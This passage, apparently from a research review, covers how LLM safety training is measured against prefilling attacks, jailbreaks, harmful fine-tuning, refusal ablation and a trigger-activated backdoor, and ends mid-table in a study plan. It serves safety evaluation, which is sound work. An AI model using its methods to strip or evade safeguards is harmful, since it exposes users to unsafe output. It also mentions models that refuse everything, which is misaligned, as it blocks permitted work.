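| Llama-2-7B | 0.2% | 0.0% | 30.1% | 64.5% | 0.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 36.7% | 0.0% | 95.8% | 91.0% | 0.6% |
| Gemma-7B | 4.2% | 0.0% | 17.5% | 10.0% | 0.2% |

Ordinary refusal training brought the direct ASR of all four models to 0.2 percent or less, but it did little to stop prefilling attacks. Mistral improved by 37 points on the direct test but by only 5 under prefilling. Llama-2, whose direct score was already almost perfect, got much worse under prefilling. More ordinary safety training doesn't necessarily make refusal survive further into a harmful answer.

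Adding harmful starts to training almost eliminated successful prefill attacks, but its effect on other attacks was uneven. Compared with ordinary training, it lowered GCG's success rate from 62 to 50 percent on Llama-3 and from 40 to 2 percent on Gemma. An attack that presents requests as programming tasks succeeded less often on Llama-3 (down from 58.8 to 46.7 percent) but more often on Mistral (up from 77.5 to 92.5 percent). The prefill curve therefore greatly overstates how much the harmful starts improved robustness in general.

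Improved resistance to prefills is more convincing when the model wasn't trained on them. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) tested a defence designed for attacks in the prompt, using prefills of 5 to 25 tokens on five models. In two sizes of Gemma 2 and in Qwen2.5-14B, the attack success rate stayed at or below 5.5 percent and hardly changed with prefill length. The other two models benefited less, and the paper concludes that some models may still need training on prefills. If a dose-response study includes recovery examples in its safety data, it should test prefills that differ from those examples in length, source and style, and report results for at least one other kind of attack.

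### Models that reason before answering

A tester can insert text at the start of a reasoning model's chain of thought or at the start of its final answer. Struppek and colleagues usually chose the first. Several models, including DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi-K2-Thinking, then wrote detailed harmful instructions in their reasoning but often refused in the final answer. The researchers counted these cases as successful attacks, which makes sense for open-weight models because the user can read the reasoning. A judge that looked only at final answers would have recorded many of them as refusals.

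Where a prefill is placed can reverse the conclusion about a model. When the researchers prefilled the reasoning of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, they got harmful answers to 25 percent of requests after trying every kind of prefill. When they left the reasoning empty and prefilled the final answer, the figure was at least 99 percent. The model seems to rely on its reasoning to decide whether to refuse, so a test that removes the reasoning also removes much of the protection.

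Removing the reasoning also takes the model further from normal use. Prefilling with empty reasoning reduced gpt-oss-120b's accuracy on a set of math problems by 10 to 54 percentage points, depending on the kind of prefill. Some newer models, such as Qwen3-Next, mostly reasoned anyway. For reasoning models, testers should draw a separate curve for each prefill position and record harm in the reasoning separately from harm in the final answer.

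### Where prefilling is still possible

Anyone who runs an open-weight model can choose the first tokens of its answer, so researchers who train their own models can always draw these curves. Access to closed models is more limited. In *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control*, Anthropic once promoted prefilling as a way to control the format of answers. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, doesn't support it, and a prefill can return an error on Claude Haiku 5.5, released in October. Claude 4.6 and later models don't support prefilling through Amazon's and Google's cloud services either, according to *Run Claude 4.6+ reliably across Anthropic, Bedrock, Vertex AI, and LiteLLM* (2026), a release note from Agno, which makes software for AI agents.

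In early 2026, Struppek and colleagues reported that several providers' interfaces still supported prefilling. But outsiders probably can't repeat the Claude Sonnet 4 experiment through Anthropic's interface, because the company scheduled that model for retirement in June 2026. Reasoning can't be turned off in Claude Opus 5.5, so its results wouldn't be directly comparable.

Blocking prefills stops users from exploiting this weakness directly, but it doesn't change the model's weights. If an optimised prompt or random sampling produces a harmful opening, the model may continue it just as readily as before. For closed models without prefilling, only the developer can measure how likely the model is to continue.

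## How many fine-tuning steps does it take to undo safety training?

After three or four steps of fine-tuning on harmful examples, the chat version of Llama-2-7B answered half of a list of harmful requests. The number of steps measures how well refusal survives changes to the weights, which prompt attacks and prefilling don't test.

### Defining the measure

Suppose a tester fine-tunes a model and finds that, after t steps, it gives harmful answers to a share f(t) of the requests on a list. If h is a level that the tester chose in advance, steps to threshold is

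T = the smallest t for which f(t) ≥ h.

*Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* (Rosati et al., 2024) used the same idea to define resistance to such training. Under strong resistance, the model never passes the threshold, however long the attacker trains it. Under weak resistance it eventually does, and the developer tries to make T too large for the attacker's budget. *Representation Noising* (2024) introduced RepNoise, a method that likewise aims to maximise the smallest number of steps a successful attack needs. Weak resistance is still the realistic goal. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) introduced BECON, which slows harmful fine-tuning but doesn't prevent it.

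Qi and colleagues (2024) provide the numbers for a worked example. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful requests paired with harmful answers, with up to 64 examples per step, and measured its ASR along the way:

| Steps | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASR | 1.5% | 22.4% | 76.4% | 87.9% |

The ASR passed 50 percent somewhere between steps 2 and 4. A straight line between those points puts the crossing at

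2 + 2 × (50 − 22.4) / (76.4 − 22.4) ≈ 3.0 steps.

For a threshold of 80 percent, the same method gives

4 + 2 × (80 − 76.4) / (87.9 − 76.4) ≈ 4.6 steps.

A model can't take part of a step, so these are estimates of where the curve crosses. At step 3 the curve is at 49.4 percent, so by the strict definition T could be 3 or 4.

The threshold has to be above every model's starting ASR and below the ASR at which fine-tuning levels off. This model's ASR was 88.9 percent after full harmful fine-tuning, so it would never have reached a threshold of 90 percent. In the experiment by Hsiung and colleagues, the copy with 1,000 safety examples started at 21.7 percent, so T would be zero for a threshold of 20 percent. No copy in that experiment reached 80 percent, even after training on harmful examples.

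Rosati and colleagues suggest using the model's harmfulness before the attack as the threshold. That suits a developer who won't accept any loss of safety. In a dose-response study, though, it would give every dose a different threshold, and chance alone could push a rate of 1.5 percent over it. If all doses share a threshold near 50 percent, the crossing point is easier to measure because the curve is steep there.

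### A scale only a few steps long

If a larger dose made this model's safety training 20 percent harder to undo, the estimated crossing would move from 3.0 to 3.6 steps. With a check every two steps, both models would probably first be measured above 50 percent at step 4, so the results would not show the difference. A model that crosses just after step 2 gets the same reading as one that crosses at step 4, although the second lasted almost twice as long.

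Adding prompts wouldn't locate the crossing much more precisely, because the steps are too coarse. With 330 requests, the standard error of a rate near 50 percent is under 3 points, while the curve rises by 27 points per step, so sampling noise shifts the crossing by only about a tenth of a step.

Undoing safety training takes few steps because fine-tuning acts most strongly on the opening of an answer. Training on a harmful answer reduces the loss, −log P, for each of its tokens. If a chat model gives the harmful opening a probability of 0.01 and a later harmful token 0.88, as in the earlier invented example, the losses are 4.6 and 0.13. Training therefore pushes hardest on the opening, where safety training had also changed the model most. Qi and colleagues measured this pattern in Llama-2-7B-Chat, where the first few tokens had the largest losses and gradients, and their probabilities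 changed most within a few steps.

They also tested the explanation with a training objective that penalised large shifts in the first five tokens. With this objective, the same harmful data raised the ASR to only 4.6 percent. The result is evidence about why ordinary fine-tuning works so quickly, but the method wouldn't defend open-weight models, because an attacker who controls the training wouldn't choose that objective.

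A smaller learning rate spreads the measurement over more steps. The learning rate sets how far the weights move at each step, so dividing it by ten should move a crossing from step 3 to somewhere near step 30, if the weights follow roughly the same path. A 20 percent difference between doses would then be about six steps, which a tester who checks every step could see.

The extra checks take time, because thirty checks with 330 requests each require generating and judging 9,900 answers. A tester can instead save the weights after every step, test the middle one, and keep halving the range that contains the crossing, which takes about five tests. This finds the first crossing only if the rate rises steadily. In *TamperTest*, Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026) checked models every 100 steps during 500-step attacks and found that safety sometimes recovered temporarily before falling again.

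Frequent checks can also produce false crossings of the 50 percent threshold. Suppose a model's true rate stays at 45 percent for ten checks of 330 requests each. Each check has about a 3 percent chance of measuring 50 percent or more. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one check does so is about 30 percent. Requiring two successive checks above the threshold makes this mistake much rarer.

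### What one step contains

In each fine-tuning step, the software averages the gradient over a batch of examples and moves the weights slightly in the direction that makes those examples more probable. The effect of a step depends on the learning rate, the batch size, the data and which weights are trained.

A step count is hard to interpret without the learning-rate schedule, because the rate often varies during training. Many training programs begin with a warm-up, in which the rate rises gradually to its full value. If it rises in equal amounts over 100 steps, the first 24 steps add up to only three steps at the full rate (0.01 + 0.02 + … + 0.24 = 3). If movement is proportional to the learning rate, a crossing that would occur at step 3 at the full rate occurs at step 24 with the warm-up, although the model is equally fragile in both cases.

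The amount of training in a given number of steps also depends on the batch size. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) lists the longest fine-tuning attacks in earlier papers. Łucki and colleagues ran up to 3,000 steps with one example per step, while Che and colleagues ran up to 16 steps with up to 64 examples per step. If Che and colleagues' longest run also used their largest batch, Łucki and colleagues' longest run had almost 190 times as many steps but processed only about three times as many examples.

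An attacker can update all the weights (full fine-tuning) or use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes them and trains a small correction to each of several weight matrices. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, a rank-8 correction has about 66,000 trainable numbers, compared with 16.8 million in the full matrix. LoRA needs less memory, but it isn't necessarily a weaker attack. One defence resisted full fine-tuning better than it resisted LoRA.

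The largest differences come from the data. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned two chat models whose ASRs were below 2 percent at the start:

| Fine-tuning data | Llama-2-7B-Chat, final ASR | Gemma-1.1-7B-IT, final ASR |
|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful examples | 88.9% | 81.6% |
| Identity shifting | 79.5% | 83.6% |
| SAMSum, summaries of chats | 23.4% | 2.0% |
| SQL Create Context, database queries | 15.4% | 2.8% |
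| GSM8K, school mathematics | 3.3% | 2.9% |

Neither model would have crossed a 50 percent threshold on any of the harmless datasets. A study of harmless fine-tuning therefore needs a lower threshold or a longer run, and its step counts can't be compared directly with those from harmful data. Perin and colleagues reported only the ASR at the end of fine-tuning, both for their different doses and for LoX. Recording ASR throughout fine-tuning would also have shown how quickly each copy changed.

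Some fine-tuning data can undo safety training in ways that a direct refusal test misses. In another experiment, Qi and colleagues trained Llama to refuse ordinary harmful requests but to answer them when the prompt contained a secret trigger. The attack success rate (ASR) was 7.6 percent without the trigger and 90.9 percent with it, so a tester who used only plain requests would have concluded that the safety training had survived.

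### Examples, tokens, compute and money

Comparing the Llama example with O'Brien and colleagues' main attack shows how much the choice of unit matters. The attack used a model of similar size and ran for 10,000 steps with 16 examples per step. The table is based on an assumed 300 tokens per example for Llama and, for both models, on the assumption that training takes about 6 × (number of parameters) × (number of tokens) operations, three times as many as reading the same text.

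| Unit | Llama-2-7B-Chat, up to the 50% crossing | O'Brien and colleagues, full attack |
|---|---|---|
| Steps | 3 | 10,000 |
| Examples processed | up to 192 | 160,000 |
| Tokens | about 58,000 | 305 million |
| Operations | 2.4 × 10¹⁵ | 1.3 × 10¹⁹ |

The second attack is about 3,300 times as long as the first in steps, 830 times in examples and 5,300 times in tokens. All three ratios are correct, so a claim about how many times more resistant one model is than another would depend heavily on the unit.

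Counting distinct examples makes sense when harmful data is hard to get. Llama had processed up to 192 examples by the crossing, counting repeats, but the attacker needed only 100 different ones. *Gradient Immunity* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes a low-budget attacker this way, as someone with one 80 GB graphics processor and around 100 harmful examples.

Compute is more useful for comparing models of different sizes, and it can be expressed as a share of what the original developer used. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) excludes attackers who could pay for a large part of a model's pretraining, since they could train an unprotected model themselves. The 10,000-step attack was far below that limit. It used 305 million tokens on a model pretrained on 550 billion, or about 0.06 percent.

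The attack took about 17 hours on two H200 processors, and the forum post *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit* estimates that it cost about $200, or 2 cents per step. A step costs more on a larger model, but the post's author knew of no rigorous study of how the number of steps needed changes with size. At a few cents per step, Llama's three steps cost almost nothing compared with the attacker's time, so dollar cost is a poor measure for models that fail quickly.

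In a dose-response study with one model size, one batch size and examples of similar length, all these units rise together. The study can therefore measure the dose in steps, as long as it also reports the settings needed to convert steps to the other units.

### Resistance that depended on the settings

In 2024, Tamirisa and colleagues developed TAR, a method that repeatedly simulates a fine-tuning attack during training and adjusts the model's weights so that the attack would fail. They tested it against up to 26 attacks and reported that it resisted hundreds of fine-tuning steps. A later version of the paper claimed resistance to up to 5,000 steps against 28 attacks.

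Tamirisa and colleagues mainly tested knowledge rather than refusal. They wanted to stop models from answering WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions on subjects related to biological, chemical and cyber weapons, and to keep attackers from restoring that ability. Their version of the method for refusing harmful requests was only marginally effective. The results others got when they repeated the attacks still offer a useful lesson for any measure based on fine-tuning steps.

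Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, ran three attacks from the original TAR paper five times each, changing only the random seed. In that paper, two of the attacks had failed completely and the third had restored accuracy to about 45 percent (guessing gives 25 percent). For each attack, the best of the five new runs exceeded 60 percent, close to the model's accuracy before TAR.

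RepNoise had the same weakness. Its developers reported that the protected model still refused more than 90 percent of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples, but their code always presented the examples in the same order. When Qi, Wei and colleagues shuffled them, at two of the learning rates the worst of five runs left the model about as harmful as an unprotected Llama.

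A small change to the learning rate schedule made one attack on TAR much more reliable. The original schedule had a 30-step warm-up followed by a constant rate, and the new one had a 100-step warm-up followed by a gradual decrease. Qi, Wei and colleagues found that TAR produced very large gradients in the first few steps, which probably threw the weights off course. The longer warm-up avoided this. TAR may therefore have made fine-tuning unstable rather than making the knowledge hard to recover.

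The safety training had probably never removed the knowledge. Fine-tuning the TAR model on data without the restricted material largely restored its accuracy, and fine-tuning the RepNoise model on 100 harmless examples was enough to make it answer many harmful questions again.

Averages can hide such failures. LoRA largely broke TAR, as Tamirisa and colleagues had themselves reported, but only 2 of the 28 attacks used LoRA, so it had little effect on the average. Qi, Wei and colleagues make a comparison with safes, where a TL-15 rating means that the safe can withstand an expert with a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes. A claim about fine-tuning steps needs a similar description of the attacker's methods.

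If the aim is to know how many steps an attacker needs, the relevant T is the lowest one found across all settings and seeds. This is only an upper bound on the true minimum, because an untried setting may give a lower T. The lowest T also tends to fall as more settings are tried, so every dose must get the same number of trials.

Failed runs also add to the number of steps an attacker needs. If a 500-step attack succeeds with 30 percent of random seeds, an attacker who restarts until it works will need about 1,700 steps on average. An attacker who tries 40 settings of 500 steps each to find one that works uses 20,000 steps, although the successful run took only 500. A tester should report both the length of the best run and the total length of the search.

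### Keeping the attacked model capable

Fine-tuning can damage a model so badly that its harmful answers are useless. *TamperBench* (2026) therefore counts an attack only if the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning, falls by no more than 10 percent of its starting value. When the researchers dropped this limit and chose the settings with the highest harmfulness score, full fine-tuning reduced Qwen3-8B's MMLU-Pro score from 59 to 18 percent, far below the minimum of about 53 percent that the limit would have allowed.

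The definition of T can include this requirement. If c(t) is the model's capability score after t steps, then T becomes the first step at which

f(t) ≥ h and c(t) ≥ 0.9 × c(0).

The 10 percent limit is a convention, and the measurement isn't exact. *TamperBench* uses 560 MMLU-Pro questions, so a score of 59 percent has a standard error of about 2 points, and the largest allowed fall is only about 6 points. Still, MMLU-Pro seems a reasonable proxy for general damage to a model's abilities. When the MMLU-Pro score fell by at least 10 percent, scores for coding, mathematics, conversation and following instructions also fell by at least that much in 79 to 89 percent of cases.

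For each combination of model and attack, the researchers tried 40 settings and kept the most harmful one that met the limit. All 21 models in the main comparison failed at least one attack, with worst-case StrongREJECT scores above 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1. Five of these models had defences against various kinds of attack. According to *TamperBench*, an earlier review by Casper and colleagues found that papers on defences often reported resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps, while outside testers usually found resistance to only several hundred.

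The final scores don't show how many fine-tuning steps each model withstood. Results from a weaker attack in the same paper suggest that this matters. When the attack used at most 64 steps and only 2 percent harmful data, Qwen3-8B's harmfulness score afterwards was 0.07 with a defence called Booster, compared with 0.56 without it. Against full-strength LoRA, no version of either defence in this comparison kept the score below 0.82. Plotting the score at each step could show both how long a defence delays the attack and its eventual failure.

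A model also has to be useful before the attack. The TAR model in *TamperBench* started with an MMLU-Pro score of about 0.18, compared with 0.45 for the same Llama model without TAR. Its worst-case harmfulness was 0.12 lower, but a model that answers badly scores low on harmfulness whether or not it refuses. For this reason, Rosati and colleagues require a resistant model to perform about as well on harmless tasks as the original. They also want it to still be able to learn harmless tasks, so that ordinary users have no reason to remove the protection.

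Dahlgren and Muhamed combine safety and capability in one number, the tamper resistance integral. At each check, they multiply the model's error rate on the biology part of WMDP by its average accuracy on general tests, then calculate the area under the resulting curve. The TAR model came last of eleven because it had lost most of its general ability.

This summary gives higher scores to models that stay safe for longer, which a single measurement at the end can't do. As Dahlgren and Muhamed point out, a model that fails at step 400 is more resistant than one that fails at step 50, even if both end up equally harmful. However, the top score went to Phi-3-Mini, which has no special defence against fine-tuning. The integral mixes resistance with ability, so it can't replace T in a dose-response study. Their checks were also too far apart to measure fast failures. The first came after 100 steps,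 while the whole rise from 1.5 to 87.9 percent in the Llama example would fit into the first 6.

Another way to combine harm and capability comes from Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*. They estimate a model's effective dangerous capability as

compliance rate × accuracy on WMDP

and calculate it before and after removing the safeguards. If a model complied with 5 percent of dangerous requests before and 95 percent after, with an accuracy of 70 percent throughout, its score would rise from 0.035 to 0.665. The toolkit includes 51 harmful examples for fine-tuning and searches for good settings automatically. In the Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families, the gap was wider for larger models.

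Unlike T, the safety gap measures how much danger refusal was preventing. A small model with little knowledge could lose its safety training in three steps and still have a small gap. The two measures are useful together because a low T matters more when the gap is large.

Dombrowski and colleagues also include refusal ablation, which requires no fine-tuning. It compares the model's internal activity on harmful and harmless prompts, finds a direction associated with refusing, and removes that direction from the weights. It preserved the quality of ordinary answers better than fine-tuning did. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* argues that resistance to fine-tuning is an incomplete measure for open-weight models, since users can manipulate prompts or internal activity with far fewer resources. A large T therefore shows that a model resists gradient training with the settings tried, but not that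 it resists these other methods.

### Resistance over thousands of steps

O'Brien and colleagues report the strongest result measured in steps, but they got it by removing knowledge rather than by training refusal. They pretrained 6.9-billion-parameter models on data with documents related to biological threats filtered out, then used the 10,000-step attack to try to teach the models the missing material. They ran the attack four times, twice with full fine-tuning and twice with LoRA. The filtered models resisted for more than ten times as long as models with the best existing post-training defences.

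This probably takes longer because the model has to learn information it never saw. A model trained to refuse still has the knowledge it needs for a harmful answer, so fine-tuning only has to change how the answer opens. When O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the filtered models on ordinary encyclopedia text, the models' scores on the biology questions didn't rise. Models that had the knowledge but were later trained to suppress it recovered quickly.

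O'Brien and colleagues also checked whether filtering pretraining data protects refusal. They took two models with 1.7 billion parameters, one pretrained on data without toxic and harmful text, and fine-tuned both on harmful answers for about 1,200 steps. The filtered model was only slightly more resistant. They think filtering works when harm depends on precise knowledge but not when it depends on a willingness to comply. The result may not hold for larger models, but it is a good reason not to compare the 10,000 steps with Llama's three steps.

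### Comparing doses when some models never reach the threshold

Some models will still be below the threshold when their run ends, so their T is censored, as in the tests with repeated attempts. Suppose a tester fine-tunes a low-dose and a high-dose model six times each, using different random seeds, checking every 20 steps and stopping at 200. Suppose also that one high-dose run stops at step 100 because the computer fails.

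| Dose | Steps to threshold in six runs |
|---|---|
| Low | 20, 40, 60, 80, 120, 160 |
| High | 60, over 100, 140, 180, over 200, over 200 |

The low-dose average is 80 steps. The high-dose average is 127 if the tester drops the three unfinished runs, and 147 if the tester uses the step at which each of them stopped. As with repeated attempts, both methods underestimate the benefit of the high dose.

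A survival curve shows the estimated share of runs that haven't yet crossed the threshold. The usual method, the Kaplan–Meier estimate, starts at 100 percent and multiplies by

1 − (runs that cross at this check) / (runs still being followed)

whenever a run crosses. In the high-dose group, one of six runs crosses at step 60, which leaves 83 percent. The computer failure at step 100 doesn't lower the curve, but it reduces the number of runs being followed to four. One of those four crosses at step 140, so the estimate falls to 0.83 × 3/4, or about 63 percent. At step 180, one of the remaining three crosses, and the estimate falls to 42 percent.

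| After step | Low dose, not yet crossed | High dose, not yet crossed |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 83% | 100% |
| 60 | 50% | 83% |
| 100 | 33% | 83% |
| 140 | 17% | 63% |
| 180 | 0% | 42% |

The median is the first step at which the curve reaches 50 percent or less. It is step 60 for the low dose and step 180 for the high dose. The medians therefore differ by an estimated factor of three, while the averages in either set differ by less than a factor of two.

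The tester can use a log-rank test to check whether chance could explain the difference. For each crossing, the tester calculates the probability that it would come from the low-dose group if the dose made no difference. At step 40, for instance, five low-dose and six high-dose runs were still being followed, so the probability was 5/11. These probabilities add up to 2.9 expected low-dose crossings, but there were 6. A difference this large would arise by chance about 2 percent of the time, although that figure is rough with so few runs.

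The method assumes that censoring is unrelated to how close a run was to crossing. This holds when a computer fails or when every run has the same step limit, but not when a model loses capability. If fine-tuning ruins a model at step 100, the attack has failed, so the tester should count the run as uncrossed up to the 200-step limit, rather than as censored at step 100, and report the number of ruined models separately.

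A study of how the dose of safety training affects its durability needs several separately trained models at each dose, with one or two fine-tuning runs on each. If six high-dose runs use different random seeds but all start from the same safety-trained model, they show only that this model's safety training withstands more fine-tuning than the low-dose model's. That difference could be due to chance in the safety training itself.

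## Do the measures agree, and how should a dose-response study use them?

Safety training that improves a model on one of these measures often improves it on others, but there are too many exceptions for any single measure to replace the rest. A dose-response study therefore needs several measures and an advance plan for interpreting the results.

### The recovery-trained model under fine-tuning

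Recovery training teaches a model to refuse partway through a harmful answer. To test whether it also protects against fine-tuning, Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the original Llama-2-7B-Chat and their recovery-trained version on the same data, with and without a ten-step learning-rate warm-up. They then gave both models plain harmful requests. The table shows the ASR after each kind of fine-tuning.

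| Fine-tuning data | Original | Recovery-trained | Original, warm-up | Recovery-trained, warm-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful examples | 88.9% | 55.2% | 89.4% | 51.5% |
| Identity shifting | 79.5% | 53.9% | 44.8% | 37.0% |
| Backdoor, requests with the trigger | 90.9% | 80.0% | 80.5% | 83.6% |
| SAMSum | 23.4% | 2.1% | 3.8% | 0.6% |
| SQL Create Context | 15.4% | 3.8% | 3.3% | 1.5% |
| GSM8K | 3.3% | 0.9% | 2.9% | 0.9% |

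The recovery-trained model did better in every comparison except the backdoor with a warm-up. Its ASR stayed below 4 percent after harmless fine-tuning, but after fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples it still answered about half of the requests.

The size of its advantage depends on the settings. On SAMSum, a ten-step warm-up protected the original model almost as well as recovery training did, and the model learned to summarise just as well. The warm-up shrank the gap between the two models from 21 points to 3. Half of the recovery training was ordinary refusals, so some of the benefit may come from a larger dose rather than from practice at recovering.

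Zhang, Estornell and colleagues got a less encouraging result with a recovery-trained Gemma-2-9B. After only 50 steps of fine-tuning on harmless Alpaca instructions, its refusal rate 100 tokens into a harmful answer fell from 90 to 10 percent. This doesn't contradict the Llama results, because Qi and colleagues tested only plain requests after fine-tuning, not prefills. A model could keep refusing plain requests while losing its ability to recover, so the prefill curve is worth measuring again after fine-tuning.

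Recovery training made the same Gemma model much more resistant to long prefills but not to AutoDAN, an attack that automatically rewrites prompts. AutoDAN succeeded on 94 percent of requests against the recovery-trained version and 92 percent against the ordinary one. On Llama-2, recovery training did help against prompt attacks.

### Comparisons across many models

Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested agreement most directly, in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*. They used eight methods to make Llama-3-8B-Instruct unlearn hazardous biology and saved eight checkpoints per method, so their models vary in dose as well as method. They added one model released by other researchers, for 65 models in total. They ran eleven attacks on each model, five through the prompt and six that altered the model's weights or internal activity.

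They then applied principal component analysis, which finds a few combinations of measures that account for most of the differences between models. Three combinations explained 89 percent of the variation in how much knowledge the attacks recovered. Harmless fine-tuning gave results similar to those of prompt attacks that don't use gradients, but fine-tuning meant to restore the knowledge gave results unlike those of any other attack.

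The researchers repeated the analysis on nine versions of the same Llama model, eight trained to refuse and one trained to comply with everything. Three combinations now explained 96 percent. This is weak evidence of closer agreement, because nine models can't produce more than eight components and the fully compliant model alone could make the attacks look correlated. In this group, Che and colleagues found no clear evidence of a reliable correlation between prompt attacks and tampering.

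Rankings on plain requests often change under attack. In *ForesightSafety Bench* (2026), Llama models looked robust when asked directly, but jailbreaks multiplied their ASR, in some cases by orders of magnitude. The ASR of some Claude models fell under the same attacks. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open-weight models on 264 requests, first plainly and then under eleven jailbreaks. Under the jailbreaks, the unsafe-answer rate rose by about 21 points on average for the three smaller models but fell for three of the five larger ones.

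The topics on which models refused most reliably also had the largest increases in unsafe answers under attack. The share of answers that were unsafe rose from 1.6 to 16.7 percent for violent crime, but fell from 20.3 to 17.7 percent for sexual content. Maple and colleagues point out that an attack has more refusals to bypass on topics that models often refuse. The 1.6 percent figure is also imprecise, since it represents only three answers out of 192.

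Some disagreements have little to do with refusal. *TamperBench* found that, after malicious tampering, instruction-tuned Qwen3 models were less harmful than their pretrained versions, while instruction-tuned Llama 3 models were slightly more harmful than theirs. The Llama models refused about as often as their pretrained versions but wrote better harmful answers. A score that combines refusal with answer quality can therefore reverse a ranking even when refusal rates are similar.

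### One trait or several?

The measures may reflect one trait because the attacks may all succeed for the same reason. Qi and colleagues argue that prefills, optimised prompts, repeated sampling and fine-tuning all work by getting past the same few opening tokens of a response. If so, a model with deeper safety training should resist all four better, and the recovery-trained Llama did.

But models sometimes swap places when the test changes. Perin and colleagues' Llama copies did so under identity shifting, and Qwen3-4B and its SafeRL version did so when the attack changed from PAIR to a gradient search. This counts against a strict one-trait account, in which every measure depends only on a hidden quantity θ and improves as θ rises. Under that account, two models could tie on an easy test and differ on a harder one, but they could swap places only by chance. Even on plain HarmBench requests,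 Stewart and colleagues needed more than one tendency to describe the models.

The number of principal components is weaker evidence for or against a single trait. Principal component analysis captures linear relationships, so a single trait can produce several components if the measures saturate at different points. An attack can also dominate the first component just because its scores vary more than the others'.

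Even the sign of a correlation can depend on which classifier judges the answers. Biroli fitted two quantities for each prompt, one for how well the model resists without added noise and one for how much noise weakens it. Across prompts, the two correlated at +0.48 when Granite Guardian judged the answers and at −0.24 when HarmBench's classifier judged the same 12 million answers.

Overall, the evidence favours treating depth as several related properties rather than one. A correlation between two measures of depth across many models doesn't mean that a larger dose will improve both. Height and weight are correlated across people, for example, but a diet changes only weight.

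A dose-response study can test whether the measures agree. Dose alone will make them move together, so the study should compare models with the same dose. If the models that last longest under fine-tuning also have the best prefill curves, the two measures probably share a cause. With five models at each of five doses, the correlation within doses would have to be at least 0.43 to reach the usual 5 percent significance level.

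### Models and doses

All the models should start from the same pretrained weights. An instruction-tuned model is a poor starting point because it has already had an unknown dose of safety training. General instruction data often contains refusals too, and the experimenter has to remove them or even the zero-dose model will get some safety training.

A reasonable set of doses is 0, 250, 1,000, 4,000, 16,000 and 64,000 safety examples. Each dose after 250 is four times the one before. Five evenly spaced doses up to 64,000 would start at 12,800, well past the range where direct refusal usually changes.

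To keep the total amount of training equal, every model can train once through 128,000 examples in random order, with safety examples making up the dose and harmless instructions making up the rest. Larger doses will still involve more updates on refusals, so a second arm is needed to separate the number of different safety examples from the amount of training on them. In that arm, some models see 4,000 safety examples 16 times each and others see 16,000 four times each, so both groups process as many safety examples as models at the top dose. More training on the same data would have been enough if they match those models' results, but the variety of examples matters if they fall short. Repeating 250 examples 256 times would mostly cause memorisation, so this arm can leave out the smallest doses.

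Each dose needs several separately trained models, with different random seeds and different samples of safety data, because a result from one run may not hold in others. In *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026), the amount of training needed to stop a model from agreeing with users' stated views seemed to jump at 72 billion parameters when measured with one seed. Two more seeds showed that the jump was specific to the first run.

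The gain in precision is easy to calculate. Suppose the number of fine-tuning steps needed to undo the training grows as Dᵇ, where D is the dose. The standard error of b is

σ / √S

where σ is the standard deviation of log₁₀(steps) among models with the same dose, and S is the sum of the squared distances of the models' log₁₀(D) values from their mean. The zero dose has no logarithm, so it serves only as a control. If σ is 0.2, one model at each of the five other doses gives a 95 percent margin of ±0.33 for b, and five models per dose give ±0.10. With one model per dose, the steps would have to rise by nearly 60 percent for each fourfold increase in dose before the trend stood out from chance. With five, a rise of about 14 percent would be enough.

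The training data must not include the test requests or close paraphrases of them. If the safety data includes jailbreaks, the study should test with different kinds of jailbreaks. Using the same held-out requests for every measure also lets researchers check whether refusals fail on the same requests under prefilling and resampling.

### Harmless prompts and capability

A model that refuses everything will do well on every measure of depth. Zhang, Xu and colleagues therefore report the harm gap:

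harm gap = refusal rate on harmful requests − refusal rate on matching harmless ones

Over three stages of Tülu 3's training, the harm gap on plain requests grew from 55 to 80 points, although the model refused slightly fewer of the harmful ones.

The harmless requests should go through the same disguises as the harmful ones. Llama-3.1-8B had a harm gap of 82 points on plain text and zero under one encoding. Some of the larger models tested by Maple and colleagues may have become safer under attack for the same reason, because they recognised the form of a jailbreak and refused whatever it contained. It is also possible that the models did not understand the disguised requests, or that the judge did not understand the answers.

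Capability needs a separate check before and after fine-tuning attacks. A general test such as MMLU-Pro can detect broad damage, and ratings of answers to harmless requests can detect a model that has become vague or terse. The experimenter should decide beforehand how much loss of capability is acceptable, and should report refusal separately from the quality of harmful answers.

The attack measures need more than one answer per request. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025) reports ten answers to each jailbreak prompt. For nearly a fifth of the prompts, the ten harm scores ranged from the lowest possible to the highest.

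Attacks also make answers harder to judge. On answers that people had labelled, the judge used by Maple and colleagues missed 16.4 percent of the harmful ones and flagged 37.9 percent of the safe ones. These error rates can't apply to the whole benchmark, where the measured unsafe rates were 11 and 19 percent. A judge that flagged 37.9 percent of safe answers would report an unsafe rate at least that high. The labelled answers were probably harder to judge than average. A dose-response study should therefore estimate error rates from a random sample of its own answers, at every dose and for every measure.

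### Outcomes and an invented example

The next table sets out one possible plan. The costs are for one model and don't include the harmless requests.

| Outcome | What it detects | Where it saturates | Cost | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct refusal | Missing or broken safety training | Near 100% refusal, often by 1,000 examples | 300 requests, one answer each | Harm gap, and an upper limit on the failure rate |
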